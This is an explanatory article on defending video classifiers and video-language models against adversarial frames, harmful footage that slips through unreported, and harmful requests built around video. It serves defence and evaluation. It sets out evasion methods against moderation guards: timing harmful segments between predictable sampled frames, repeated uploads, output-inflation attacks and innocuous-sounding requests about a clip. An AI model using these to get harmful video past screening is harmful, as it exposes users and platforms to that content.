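# Defending video models against adversarial and harmful video

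## What video models receive, and the three problems a defence must meet

Defending video models means keeping software that interprets video from failing dangerously. The failure can come from footage that somebody has tampered with, footage that is itself harmful, or a user who combines footage with a harmful request. The work draws on research into adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a machine-learning model err) and on content moderation, the screening of uploads against a platform's rules. Research on adversarial examples began mostly with still images, and when Lo and Patel wrote *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), they knew of only a handful of published defences for video.

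Two kinds of model need defending. A video classifier assigns a video one label, such as an action, from a fixed list. A video-language model is a language model that receives video frames and a text prompt and answers in text.

### From footage to output

A two-minute clip at 30 frames a second contains 3,600 still images, and neither kind of model normally receives all of them. Frame sampling first selects the few frames that a model or a guard receives, and a skipped frame cannot affect the result.

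*PAT* (Thakur and Li, 2021) tested a defence on two fairly typical video classifiers. The first takes 40 frames, each shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels. An image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, a recurrent network processes these lists in order while updating a running summary, and the last layers convert the summary into a probability for each of 101 human actions. The classifier outputs the most probable action. The second classifier, C3D, takes 16 frames and assigns the clip one of 27 hand gestures. It applies filters that span several frames at once, so motion enters the calculation early. Each classifier labelled about nine in ten ordinary videos correctly. Both output only a single label from a fixed list, so the output can't show that something else also happened in the clip.

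A video-language model takes a longer route, which Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, set out in general form:

1. The system samples N frames, usually at even spacing.
2. A vision encoder converts each frame into P visual tokens, the vectors that stand for the frame from here on.
3. A reduction step merges or drops some of these tokens. Averaging a 14 × 14 grid down to 7 × 7, for example, leaves 49 tokens of 196.
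4. A projector maps the remaining tokens into the space of the language model's text tokens.
5. The language model receives the visual tokens and the L tokens of the prompt as one sequence, and writes its answer.

Models differ in the details. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token and adds the timestamp of each group of frames to the sequence as text, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). But sampling frames at even intervals and then reducing the number of tokens was still the conventional design when *Enhancing Visual Token Representations for Video Large Language Models* came out in 2026.

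The reason for all this thinning is the token budget. If B is the most tokens the language model accepts, then

N × P + L ≤ B

where P is the number of tokens per frame after any reduction. Cao and colleagues give 8,192 as the limit for GPT-4, which is small by present standards but makes the arithmetic easy. With a prompt of 200 tokens and 196 tokens per frame, 40 frames fit. Cut each frame to 49 tokens and 163 frames fit. So a designer can buy coverage in time with detail in space, and the cost of that trade is that a small object in a corner may end up sharing a token with the wall behind it.

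Current limits are much larger, but video still fills them. *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025) reports that two minutes of video at 24 frames a second would produce more than two million visual tokens if the model took every frame. Gemini models take one frame a second by default and use 258 tokens per frame at high resolution, according to Google's documentation, *Video understanding*. At those rates, an hour of video uses about 929,000 tokens for the pictures and 115,000 for the sound, which roughly fills a one-million-token window. At low resolution, which uses 66 tokens per frame, about three hours fit.

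Many open models use far fewer frames than their context windows allow, because every token adds delay. *Tango* (2026) runs LLaVA-Video-7B on 64 frames of 182 tokens each and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 32 frames of at most 256 tokens each. Token counts should be reported with their settings, because they can vary even for the same model and number of frames. For 32 frames on Qwen3-VL, *TTF* (2026) gives 8,192 tokens at 448 × 448 pixels, while *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) gives about 3,000.

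Zhao and colleagues also measured how quickly the frames of a video stop resembling each other. On their scale, frames from two unrelated videos typically score 0.05. Frames of the same long video score 0.28 when they are one second apart, 0.15 at two seconds and 0.09 at three. With 32 evenly spaced frames, any video longer than about a minute has gaps of more than two seconds; 256 frames of a one-hour video are 14 seconds apart. The temporal consistency check, one of the main defences, flags a frame or video when a model's outputs on neighbouring frames disagree more than natural motion explains. On a long video, the frames that reach the language model are too far apart for this comparison, so the check has to take closely spaced frames from the original file.

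Half of the 16 open models that Zhao and colleagues examined encode frames in pairs, in a way that comes close to adding the two images together. This does little harm when the frames are a fraction of a second apart. When the frames come from different scenes, the tokens hold something like a double exposure, so an image guard that inspects each frame separately works from cleaner images than the model processes.

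Sampling rules also vary. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) gives Qwen3-VL two frames a second up to a limit of 2,048, which a video reaches after about 17 minutes. It gives InternVL3.5 32 frames regardless of the video's length, and GPT-5 one frame a second, with four frames tiled into a single image for videos longer than 80 seconds. Google warns that one frame a second may lose detail in fast action, and its newer models offer an "agentic" mode in which the model selects which parts of a video to load based on the prompt. A guard that screens a fixed sample in advance may therefore miss frames that the model later loads.

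### Altered pixels, unreported footage and harmful answers

Three different things can go wrong along this route, and they have little in common beyond the video file.

An attacker can alter a video's pixel values by a small amount, called a perturbation, computed to make the model err. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's aim for images as finding, for a model f and an input x, an x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The same aim applies to video. The number ε limits the size of the change, usually to a level that a viewer would hardly notice. For example, a security camera's classifier might label a fight as dancing, although anyone watching the recording would see a fight.

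A sparse attack perturbs a few frames and a dense attack perturbs all of them. In Thakur and Li's sparse tests, the altered frames were 9 of 40 for one classifier and 4 of 16 for the other. Altering a few frames can be enough to fool a recurrent network because it carries the effect of one frame into its processing of the next. Other attacks are visible. Lo and Patel include a conspicuous rectangle and a patterned border around the picture, which represent objects such as a printed sticker in front of the camera. They found that a classifier trained on faint perturbations typically remained vulnerable to visible ones, and that the reverse was also true. Passing a test against one kind is therefore little evidence that a defence will work against the other.

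Unreported footage is harmful content that any viewer could see but that the model or the guard fails to report. It requires no computed perturbation, or even an attacker. Suppose somebody edits a few seconds of real violence into a long cartoon compilation, and a parent asks for a summary that turns out to describe only the cartoons. Cao and colleagues found that video-language models often leave out such content. The fault could lie at any of three stages in the pipeline above. The sampler may have skipped the scene, which sampling more frames would fix. More frames would not help if token reduction blurred the scene, or if the language model received the evidence but wrote about something else.

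A video and a request can be harmful together even when neither is harmful alone. Suppose a user uploads a clip of someone forcing open a parked car and asks, "How do I do what he is doing?" The question is unobjectionable and the clip could come from a news report, but together they amount to a request for help with theft. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this problem with 2,264 pairs of video and text. Half the pairs contain an openly harmful request, and half contain a harmless-sounding one that refers to the video. Across the 24 models tested, the harmless-sounding requests drew a harmful answer 67.2% of the time on average, more often than the openly harmful ones. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure illustrates the problem but may not reflect current products.

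The defences in the table below are frame selection, the temporal consistency check, frame-level guards, video guard models and safety training. A frame-level guard is an image moderation model that runs separately on each sampled frame. A video guard model takes many frames together and checks the whole video against a policy. Safety training trains the video-language model further so that it declines or answers safely when the combination of video and request calls for it.

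| Defence | Altered pixels | Unreported footage | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or better-chosen frames | No | Yes, if sampling caused the miss | No |
| Temporal consistency check | Yes | No | No |
| Frame-level guard | No, and it can be a target itself | Yes, if a single frame shows the harm | Only if a frame breaks the rules by itself |
| Video guard model | No, and it can be a target itself | Yes, including harm that unfolds over time | Partly, if it also receives the request |
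| Safety training | No | Partly, if the scene reaches the model | Yes |

The consistency check shows most clearly why solving one problem may not help with another. *AdvIT* (Xiao et al., 2019) uses such a check to find adversarial frames in a video. It detects breaks between a frame and its neighbours, regardless of what the frame shows, and an altered frame may show only a man waving. The clip of the car theft is ordinary camera footage in which every frame follows smoothly from the last, so even a perfect tampering detector would pass it, and the model would go on to answer the question. Moderation has the opposite gap, because a guard that knows every category of violence has no reason to stop the altered video of the man waving.

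A single video can also pose more than one of these problems. *FrameShield* (2025) studies detectors of abnormal events in footage and tests them against perturbations of at most half a brightness level out of 255. If such a perturbation causes an event to go unreported, the operator needs both a way to detect abnormal events and a defence against altered pixels.

### Measuring a defence

Most results in this field come from sorting inputs into two groups, such as altered and clean or harmful and harmless, and counting how often the detector agrees with that sorting. The four counts are true positives (TP), bad inputs that the detector flags; false negatives (FN), bad inputs it misses; false positives (FP), harmless inputs it flags; and true negatives (TN), harmless inputs it passes.

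- Detection rate, also called recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad inputs that the detector flags.
- False alarm rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless inputs that it flags.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that are right.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the bad inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are harmful, a guard with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 90 harmful videos and 495 harmless ones, so its precision is about 15%. On a test set that is half harmful, the same guard's precision would be about 95%.

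A detector's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per frame or per video. Thakur and Li report both, and their "frame detection rate" is, by its formula, the share of all frames that the detector classifies correctly, which differs from recall. They call a video adversarial once the detector has flagged at least three of its frames. A higher threshold missed more altered videos, and a lower one flagged more clean ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean frames, and its mistakes were independent, about 87% of clean 40-frame videos would have at least one flag and about 32% would have three or more. Real mistakes tend to cluster on similar frames, so the true numbers would differ, but a detector with a low false alarm rate per frame can still flag too many clean videos to be useful.

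Detection rate and false alarm rate rise and fall together as the threshold changes, so researchers often plot one against the other over all thresholds and report the area under the curve, or AUC. This equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad input above a random harmless one. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than guessing. AUC doesn't show how well the detector performs at the one threshold an operator will use, and each result is specific to the test set used. For detectors of AI-generated video, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6% on public test sets, but averages of 43.9% to 57.3% on a new collection.

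Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants. For a classifier, that outcome is a wrong label, and if a detector screens the input, the video must also get past it. For a video-language model, someone has to decide which answers are harmful. Liu and colleagues use a second language model to score each answer from 1 to 5, and count an attack as successful if the score is above a threshold they fitted to human judgements. This judge agreed with people on 91% of answers, but it marked as harmful 12.3% of the answers that people considered safe and failed to flag 5.8% of the harmful ones. If those error rates held for a model that never gave a harmful answer, its measured attack success rate would still be about 12%, so small differences between well-defended models may be due to the judge's errors.

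### What the attacker knows

All of these numbers also depend on an assumption about how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. This scale combines knowledge of the model with knowledge of the detector that protects it, and Aldahdooh and colleagues separate the two.

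That gives four cases. An attacker who knows neither the model nor the defence can probe the system from outside, or compute a perturbation on a similar model and hope that it transfers. One who knows only the model can compute the perturbation directly but takes no account of the detector, so a detector can look very good against such an attacker. An attacker may know only the defence when a company puts a freely downloadable guard in front of a private model. One who knows both can look for a video that misleads the model and also gets past the detector. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which all ten detectors tested failed against attacks built to defeat them.

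Papers' labels for what an attacker knows are not always reliable. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, while other authors use "white-box" for an attacker who has the model's weights but does not know about the detector. Some evaluations assume an attacker who knows even less. Lo and Patel point out that the developers of one earlier video defence had tested it only against black-box attacks. For unreported footage and harmful answers, the attacker may need no inside knowledge, only a video and an ordinary user account.

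## Choosing which frames to inspect, and what scanning costs

Anyone building a video moderation system must first decide which frames to inspect, because that choice limits what later checks can find and determines much of the cost.

### How often a sample misses a short segment

Suppose a system takes one frame every s seconds, and a harmful segment lasting d seconds starts at a random moment. If d is at least as long as s, at least one frame must fall inside the segment. If d is shorter, a frame falls inside only when the segment starts less than d seconds before that frame, which is true of a fraction d/s of all possible starting moments. The chance of missing the segment is therefore

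P(miss) = 1 − d/s, for d < s

Sixteen frames spread evenly over a two-minute video are 7.5 seconds apart, so they miss a 4-second segment about 47% of the time. Thirty-two frames spread over an hour are 112.5 seconds apart and miss the same segment about 96% of the time. These numbers vary slightly with where the first and last sampled frames fall. If the 16 frames include the first and last frames of the video, the gaps grow to 8 seconds and the chance of a miss to about 50%.

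When N frames are sampled evenly from a video of T seconds, the spacing s is T/N, and the chance of missing a segment of d seconds is 1 − dN/T. If the video gets twice as long and N stays the same, the chance of catching a short segment halves. Cao and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 random insertions for each setting and describe the growth in omissions as exponential, although the formula gives a miss rate that flattens as it approaches 100%. Either way, sampling 32 frames barely screens an hour of footage.

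By the same reasoning, an average of d/s frames land inside a segment, and the count in any single case is one of the two whole numbers on either side of d/s. In the simulation, when 16 frames were sampled, no more than one ever landed in a segment shorter than 6% of the video. A single frame may be too little to change a model's answer. To get k frames in every segment, a designer has to space them d/k seconds apart.

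### Hiding the positions without losing the guarantee

The formula assumes that the segment's position is random. Someone who knows that a guard takes a frame at 0, 4, 8 and 12 seconds can put a segment shorter than four seconds between two of those frames, and the guard will miss it every time.

Choosing each frame independently at random removes the pattern but can leave long gaps between frames. Each frame has a d/T chance of landing in a segment of length d in a video of length T, so n frames all miss it with probability (1 − d/T)ⁿ. With 900 random frames from an hour of video, the chance of missing a 4-second segment is about 37%, whereas 900 evenly spaced frames would always catch it. Reducing that chance to 1% with random selection alone would take about 4,140 frames.

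A better method inspects frames at a fixed interval of s seconds but keeps the starting point secret. For each video, the system picks a secret random number u between 0 and s and takes frames at u, u + s, u + 2s and so on. Any segment of at least s seconds still contains an inspected frame. A shorter segment, lasting d seconds, contains one with probability d/s wherever someone places it, because nobody outside the system knows u.

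Picking one random moment within each interval is weaker, since two neighbouring picks can be almost 2s apart. The table compares the four methods for 900 frames in an hour. The last column is for an attacker who knows the method but not the random numbers.

| Placement of the frames | Misses a 4-second segment at random | Misses a 2-second segment at random | Misses a 2-second segment placed by an attacker |
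|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Independent random moments | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| One random moment per 4-second interval | 17% | 52% | 56% |
| Grid with a secret random start | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The secret start takes no extra computation, so there is little reason to run a guard on a fixed grid. Its weakness is that people may be able to upload the same video repeatedly. If each upload gets a fresh start, the chance that at least one of k uploads gets through is 1 − (d/s)ᵏ. For the 4-second segment and 16 frames in two minutes, that is 47% after one upload and 85% after three. To reduce this risk, an operator can reuse the same secret start for identical files and sample near-copies of previously checked files more densely.

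Video copy detection systems, which look for reused footage, can be vulnerable to attack when they sample frames at predictable positions. Fojcik and Syga (2025), in *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*, examined a winning system from a 2023 competition run by Meta. The system takes one frame from each second, at a position anyone can work out. Interference at only those positions cut its micro-average precision by more than 60%. This score is high when true matches rank above false ones across all searches.

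Their replacement measures how much each frame differs from the one before, smooths the resulting curve, and takes the frame midway between two peaks, which tends to lie inside a scene. Under the same interference, its score fell by about 5% with light smoothing and 7% with heavier smoothing. With heavier smoothing, it also processed 3.27 videos a second, against 1.58 for the competition system. Taking the frames at the peaks instead of midway between them, with light smoothing, made the score fall from 0.93 to 0.37.

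The result is only partly encouraging for moderation. The interference targeted the old system's positions, and none of the three kinds that Fojcik and Syga describe was computed against the new rule, which anyone who has the video can also run. The new rule also saves time partly by taking fewer frames, and they warn that heavy smoothing can skip short scenes, the ones a guard most needs to catch.

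### The price of full coverage

To catch every segment of d seconds, a scan must sample frames at most d seconds apart, so a video of T seconds needs T/d frames. The next table gives the number of tokens needed for an hour of video at 256 tokens a frame, which is typical for open models, and at 70, which Google's cloud documentation lists as the default for some of its models.

| Shortest segment always caught | Frames per hour | Tokens at 256 a frame | Tokens at 70 a frame |
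|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 900 | 230,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 second | 3,600 | 921,600 | 252,000 |
| Half a second | 7,200 | 1,843,200 | 504,000 |

These counts buy one frame per segment. Three frames in every 4-second segment would take 2,700 frames, or 691,200 tokens at the higher rate.

Gemini's default of one frame a second corresponds to the middle row. It catches every segment that lasts at least a second and misses half-second segments half the time. Google lets the caller set a different frame rate or send only part of a video, but only in what it calls static mode, which extracts frames at a fixed rate and loads them all at once. The caller can also choose how many tokens each frame uses. For an hour of video, 230,400 tokens allow one frame every 4 seconds (900 frames) at 256 tokens each, or nearly one a second (about 3,490 frames) at the low-resolution rate of 66. Low resolution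 suits a scan for full-screen scenes better than one for small objects.

An operator can split the hour into several requests. At two frames a second, 60 one-minute pieces need 30,720 tokens each at the higher rate. The total is the same 1.8 million, but every piece fits into an ordinary context window. Splitting also makes a short segment a larger share of the frames in its request. A 4-second segment supplies 8 of the 120 frames in a one-minute piece, or about 7%, compared with 8 of 7,200 in a single request for the full hour. However, the guard now makes 60 decisions per video, and false alarms accumulate with each one.

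Token counts also leave out the time needed to read the file, decode it and run the image encoder. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports the computing time for 1,337 questions about long videos with Qwen2-VL, on Nvidia's A100 processors. The 2-billion-parameter model needed 14.3 processor-hours, the 7-billion model 15.0, and the 72-billion model 26.4, or about 39, 40 and 71 seconds a question. The largest model took less than twice as long as the smallest, despite being 36 times larger, which suggests that much of the work doesn't depend on the size of the language model. At 40 seconds each, 10,000 videos a day would keep nearly five such processors busy around the clock. In a two-stage system, using a small model as the first filter may therefore save less computing time than its size suggests.

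PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* reports a cost of about $0.10 per question for Gemini 3.7 Flash on a benchmark of hour-long videos, with roughly 90% accuracy. That price is for Gemini's agentic mode, where the model chooses what to load. At that rate, asking one question about each of 10,000 hour-long uploads would cost around $1,000. The accuracy figure is for ordinary questions, so it is not a detection rate for harmful footage.

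An uploader can also try to make scanning more expensive. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that altered videos could make open models write up to 205 times as much as usual and take more than 15 times as long. A limit on output length contains most of this. Those tests already had a limit of 512 tokens, but a guard that returns only a category and a yes or no could work with perhaps 20. A time limit for each video contains the rest, as long as the system holds any video that exceeds the limit for review instead of letting it through. A timeout alone is weak evidence of an attack, since Google warns that long requests can also time out when demand is high.

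### Whether missed frames explain unreported footage

Sampling more frames reduces omissions only if sparse sampling caused them. Cao and colleagues present sparse sampling as a main cause, but their tests can be used to check whether it is.

The researchers paired 200 ordinary videos at random with harmful clips, ten each of violence, crime and pornography. The harmful material appeared either as a 4-second full-screen segment at a random moment or, throughout the video, as a small inset or a see-through layer over the whole picture. People could see it clearly in all three conditions. The researchers then asked five open video-language models directly whether the video contained, for example, violence, and counted a "no" as an omission.

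On average, the models failed to report the brief segment in 99% of cases for violence, 91% for crime and 100% for pornography. The corresponding rates were 98%, 87% and 76% for the inset, and 93%, 82% and 93% for the see-through layer.

Once the number of frames is known, the coverage formula predicts how much of the first result sampling can explain. Cao and colleagues list the models' usual frame counts but don't state which counts their tests used. Published sample code gives some indication. The code in lmms-lab's *LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2*, the developers' model card, samples 64 evenly spaced frames. The code in Hugging Face's *LLaVA-NeXT-Video Model Card*, which covers a close relative of two other tested models, samples 8. For VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, the counts in the table below come from Cao and colleagues' list. The predictions are for a 4-second segment in a two-minute video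 with evenly spaced frames.

| Model | Usual frames | Predicted share missed by sampling | Brief segment omitted | Inset omitted | See-through layer omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 64 | 0% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 8 | 73% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 8 | 73% | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 8 or 16 | 73% or 47% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 16 | 47% | 98% | 98% | 95% |

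The clearest case is LLaVA-Video-7B, where sampling explains none of the omissions if the tests used the usual setting of 64 frames. At that setting, the model receives a frame every 1.9 seconds from a two-minute video, so two or three frames must show the harmful segment. It still answered "no" in 95% of cases.

For the other models, sampling could explain a large part of the omission rate, but not all of it. If sampling misses a share m of the segments and the model omits a share q of those it receives, the total omission rate is m + (1 − m)q. VideoLLaMA2's rate of 97% implies that q is about 94% with 16 frames and about 89% with 8.

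Longer videos narrow the gap between the predicted and observed miss rates but don't close it. In a three-minute video, 8 evenly spaced frames would miss a 4-second segment 82% of the time, well below the observed 97%, and chance variation over 200 videos is only about 3 percentage points. With 4 frames, the lowest setting listed for the LLaVA-NeXT models, the predicted miss rate at that length is 91%. That is close to the 93% observed for the 32-billion-parameter version, so whether frame sampling explains that model's misses depends on the unreported setting. The prediction is only a rough guide for ShareGPT4Video, because that model selects key frames instead of spacing them evenly.

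The other two conditions give stronger evidence because the inset and the see-through layer appear in every frame, so no sampling rule could miss them. The models still omitted them in 71% to 100% of cases. For the inset, the reduction of visual tokens is a plausible cause. When the researchers enlarged the inset for LLaVA-Video-7B, omissions fell below 20% once it covered a quarter of the picture. This also shows that the model could recognise such content when it was large enough and always present, although its results for crime fluctuated at larger sizes.

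Cao and colleagues also compared this model with its own vision encoder, SigLIP. They gave both the same inputs, with 100 harmless videos and 100 harmful ones for each category, and used a probing method to obtain a decision directly from the encoder's output. The two did comparably well on the harmless videos, but the full model did much worse than the encoder on the harmful ones. An encoder can't detect what is absent from its input, so when only the encoder succeeded, the evidence had reached the system and was lost later. The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because making one yes-or-no decision is easier than answering a question in words with a general model. The result still suggests a safeguard that takes little extra compute: running a separate classifier on the encoder's output instead of relying on the language model's summary alone.

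These models were also unreliable when they answered "yes." The researchers asked them for the time, position and description of the harmful scene, and every time range was wrong in the examples presented. In one video less than two minutes long, a theft occurred at 51 seconds, but the model placed it at 59 minutes and described a woman in a hospital. An operator can catch some of these errors automatically by requiring a timestamp with each report, rejecting timestamps past the end of the video, and sending the frames around the others to a second check.

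The same team tested denser sampling, choosing frames by relevance, and adding a second model as a detector. These brought only limited improvement, and omission rates remained as high as 71% to 95%. The team attributes this to the coarse sampling that still comes first. That may be true for brief segments, but the inset and layer results suggest that a system that received every frame would still miss a lot.

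These results come from open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that are now old, and the researchers did not test commercial products. They suggest that such products may share the weakness and mention that Gemini 1.5 Pro takes 16 frames per video, but that figure is out of date for Gemini. At the current default, a two-minute video supplies 120 frames, and a 4-second segment appears in four of them. An operator still has to test whether the model in use reports what those four frames show.

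### Letting the question choose the frames

Much recent work tries to get more out of a fixed number of frames by choosing them to suit the user's question. Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Greedy Frame Selection for Long-Video Understanding*, starts from a pool of candidates taken at one frame a second, with a maximum of 1,000. The method scores a set S of frames on two things, relevance to the question and coverage of the rest of the pool. In simplified notation, the score is

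F(S) = w × Σᵢ relevance(i) + (1 − w) × Σⱼ maxᵢ similarity(i, j)

where i runs over the selected frames, j over all candidates, and w sets the balance. The second term is high when every candidate has a close match among the selected frames. The method adds frames one at a time, always taking the one that raises the score most. For scores of this kind, the result is certain to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

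Huang found that choosing frames for a mix of relevance and coverage beat even spacing on two long-video benchmarks, especially with few frames. The best balance depends on the question, so a small text classifier uses it to pick one of four settings. *Towards Fast and Effective Long Video Understanding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates the frames in a narrow stretch of video when the question is about a particular moment and spreads them out when it is about the whole video. With 64 frames, this method helped an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL outperform GPT-4o by 15.8% on average.

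Selecting frames by their relevance to the user's question can miss harmful content. If a parent asks for the plot of a cartoon compilation, the question steers the selector towards the cartoons, and a few seconds of real violence may score as irrelevant. An operator can run the selector again with a fixed question for each category of harm, but this won't find segments that never entered the candidate pool. If 1,000 candidates cover an hour evenly, they are 3.6 seconds apart, and a 2-second segment has a 44% chance of falling between them. The 63% guarantee applies only to the selector's score, and a selection can score well without containing the harmful frame.

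Benchmark gains are also a poor guide to how well a selector finds brief events. In *TempCore*, Ok and Lee replaced the most relevant frames with the least relevant ones across six benchmarks and eight models. For a large majority of questions, the choice of frames made little difference. A selector can therefore raise its average score without getting much better at finding a four-second scene.

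A model may also answer without having seen the evidence. *VirtueBench* (2026) compares models on 64 evenly spaced frames and reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored well below LLaVA-Video-7B on one long-video benchmark, probably because the Qwen model declines to answer when the frames lack the necessary information and the benchmark marks this as a failure. A moderator would prefer the model that declines. Better still, the system can report the sampling interval with each verdict, so that a moderator who reads "no violence found" also knows how long a segment the system could have missed.

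Commercial services now offer question-driven selection too. A change log by TechDevNotes (2026) dates Google's guidance on choosing between the static and agentic modes to 1 September 2026. In agentic mode, the model can read the transcript first, then load frames or sound from the parts that seem useful. Google claims this uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves quality by about 7% on long videos, and tbreak reports that Google also claims up to 66% lower costs. PPC Land notes that the largest token saving and the largest accuracy gain come from different tests, so a user may not get both at once.

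Google recommends starting with agentic mode in general, but using static mode for tasks that need precision across the whole clip. Screening needs that precision because a transcript may give no hint of a silent assault, and a model that reads only the transcript around that moment would have nothing to prompt it to load the frames. The service lists each load as a step in its response, so an operator can confirm that the model loaded parts of the video. In Google's published example, these entries include identifiers but no times, so they wouldn't show which minutes the model skipped.

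A practical approach reserves part of the frame budget for an evenly spaced grid with a secret start and lets a selector choose the remaining frames. The grid still guarantees at least one frame from any segment longer than its spacing, and the selector can take more frames wherever something seems suspicious. Guard models can use a similar idea. SafeWatch, for example, divides a video into events before sampling frames and discards less useful tokens. To test a selector, an operator can insert harmless marker clips of known length at random moments and count how many appear in the selected frames. A selector that catches fewer clips than an even grid with the same number of frames is worse for moderation, even if it improves the benchmark score.

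## Detecting altered frames by comparing neighbours

After choosing its frames, a system can run a temporal consistency check, which compares each one with its neighbours in the original file. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture, so a large difference between the model's outputs for them is suspicious.

### Why a perturbation tends not to survive motion

An attacker computes a perturbation for exact pixel positions. It makes one pixel slightly brighter and the one beside it slightly darker, in a pattern whose effects combine across the frame to make the model's output wrong. If the camera pans and the picture moves three pixels to the left by the next frame, a defender can shift the earlier frame's pixels by the same amount to make a second version of the later frame. This copy contains no perturbation if the earlier frame was clean. If the attacker altered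 the earlier frame too, the shift moves that frame's perturbation away from the positions it was computed for, and real motion also stretches and blends pixels, which damages the pattern further. The model is then likely to produce the correct output for the copy but still produce a wrong one for the altered later frame.

*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) adds a reason why the difference shows up so clearly in the output. A neural network's calculations are largely linear, so a change too faint to see can grow from layer to layer until it alters the label. Natural changes from one frame to the next are also slight, but they usually don't alter the label. These are only tendencies, since an attacker can try to build a perturbation that survives motion, and the label sometimes changes in ordinary footage without an attack.

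### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

AdvIT, which Lo and Patel count among the first detectors of adversarial video frames, turns the idea into a procedure. Xiao et al. test a frame Xₜ as follows:

1. Take the k frames that come before Xₜ.
2. For each of these, use a neural network to estimate the optical flow, which gives the horizontal and vertical distance that each pixel has moved by the time of Xₜ.
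3. Add a little random noise to the flow.
4. Move the earlier frame's pixels along the noisy flow. The result is a pseudo-frame, a prediction of what Xₜ should look like.
5. Run the model on Xₜ and on each pseudo-frame, and score how well the outputs agree.
6. Flag Xₜ if the agreement falls below a threshold.

In symbols, the pseudo-frame from i frames back is

X̂ = warp(R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ) + α, Xₜ₋ᵢ)

where R is the flow estimator and α is the noise. The noise keeps an attacker from predicting the pseudo-frame exactly, and Xiao et al. report almost the same detection rate against an adaptive attack.

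What counts as agreement depends on the task. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds, so AdvIT compares the boxes in the real frame with those in the pseudo-frame. The overlap of two boxes, or intersection over union, is

IoU = A / (w × h + w′ × h′ − A)

where A is the area they share and the other letters are their widths and heights. For each box in the pseudo-frame, AdvIT takes the largest overlap with any box in the real frame, then averages these values. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels that are 10 pixels apart score 0.82. If an attack makes a car vanish from the real frame, the car's box in the pseudo-frame scores 0, unless it happens to overlap something else.

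This measure ignores labels, so it would not change if an attack relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone without moving the box. Because it starts from the boxes in the pseudo-frame, extra boxes found only in the real frame don't lower the score either. An operator can account for both kinds of change by also comparing labels and running the calculation in both directions.

For action recognition, AdvIT tests a whole clip at once. The classifier gives each of N frames a score for each of C actions. AdvIT strings these N × C scores together and converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. It does this for the real clip, which gives a distribution F, and again with every frame replaced by its pseudo-frame, which gives F̂. The disagreement is

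D = KL(F‖F̂) + KL(F̂‖F), with KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so AdvIT uses both orders. Xiao et al. call D an average, but their formula is a sum; either works if the threshold uses the same version. A high D suggests an altered frame, whereas for boxes a low score does.

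In the standard tests on object detection, human pose estimation and segmentation (labelling every pixel), the AUC was at least 97% for every attack and every k, and usually 100%. This held even when the attacker had also altered each of the earlier frames independently. When Xiao et al. changed the size of the perturbation, measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the AUC stayed at 100% for segmentation but varied more for the other two tasks, as the table shows.

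| Earlier frames used (k) | Objects, size 2 | Objects, size 16 | Objects, size 32 | Pose, size 2 | Pose, size 16 | Pose, size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.15% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.7% |

At an AUC of 83.5%, a clean frame looks more suspicious than an altered one about one time in six. Using five earlier frames reduces this to one in twenty. Larger perturbations are easier for a person to see but were harder for AdvIT to detect, possibly because they also disturb the flow estimate.

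Using more earlier frames improved the detection of altered frames, even though the predicted frames (pseudo-frames) became less accurate. For object detection, the typical pixel error of the pseudo-frames rose from 0.069 with one earlier frame to 0.104 with five. In a separate segmentation test, Xiao et al. raised the error from 0.045 to 0.16 by adding noise to the optical flow, and AdvIT still caught every altered frame. A rough prediction therefore seems to be enough, at least when the attack changes the output as drastically as it did in that test.

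In Xiao et al.'s tests, the check took about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. If that is the time per frame, only the fastest checks could keep up with live video at 30 frames a second, and checking all 3,600 frames of a two-minute clip would take about 2 to 24 minutes on 2019 hardware. Checking only the frames that the model will receive, say 32, against the frames just before them would take about 1 to 13 seconds.

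### Counting frames that disagree with both neighbours

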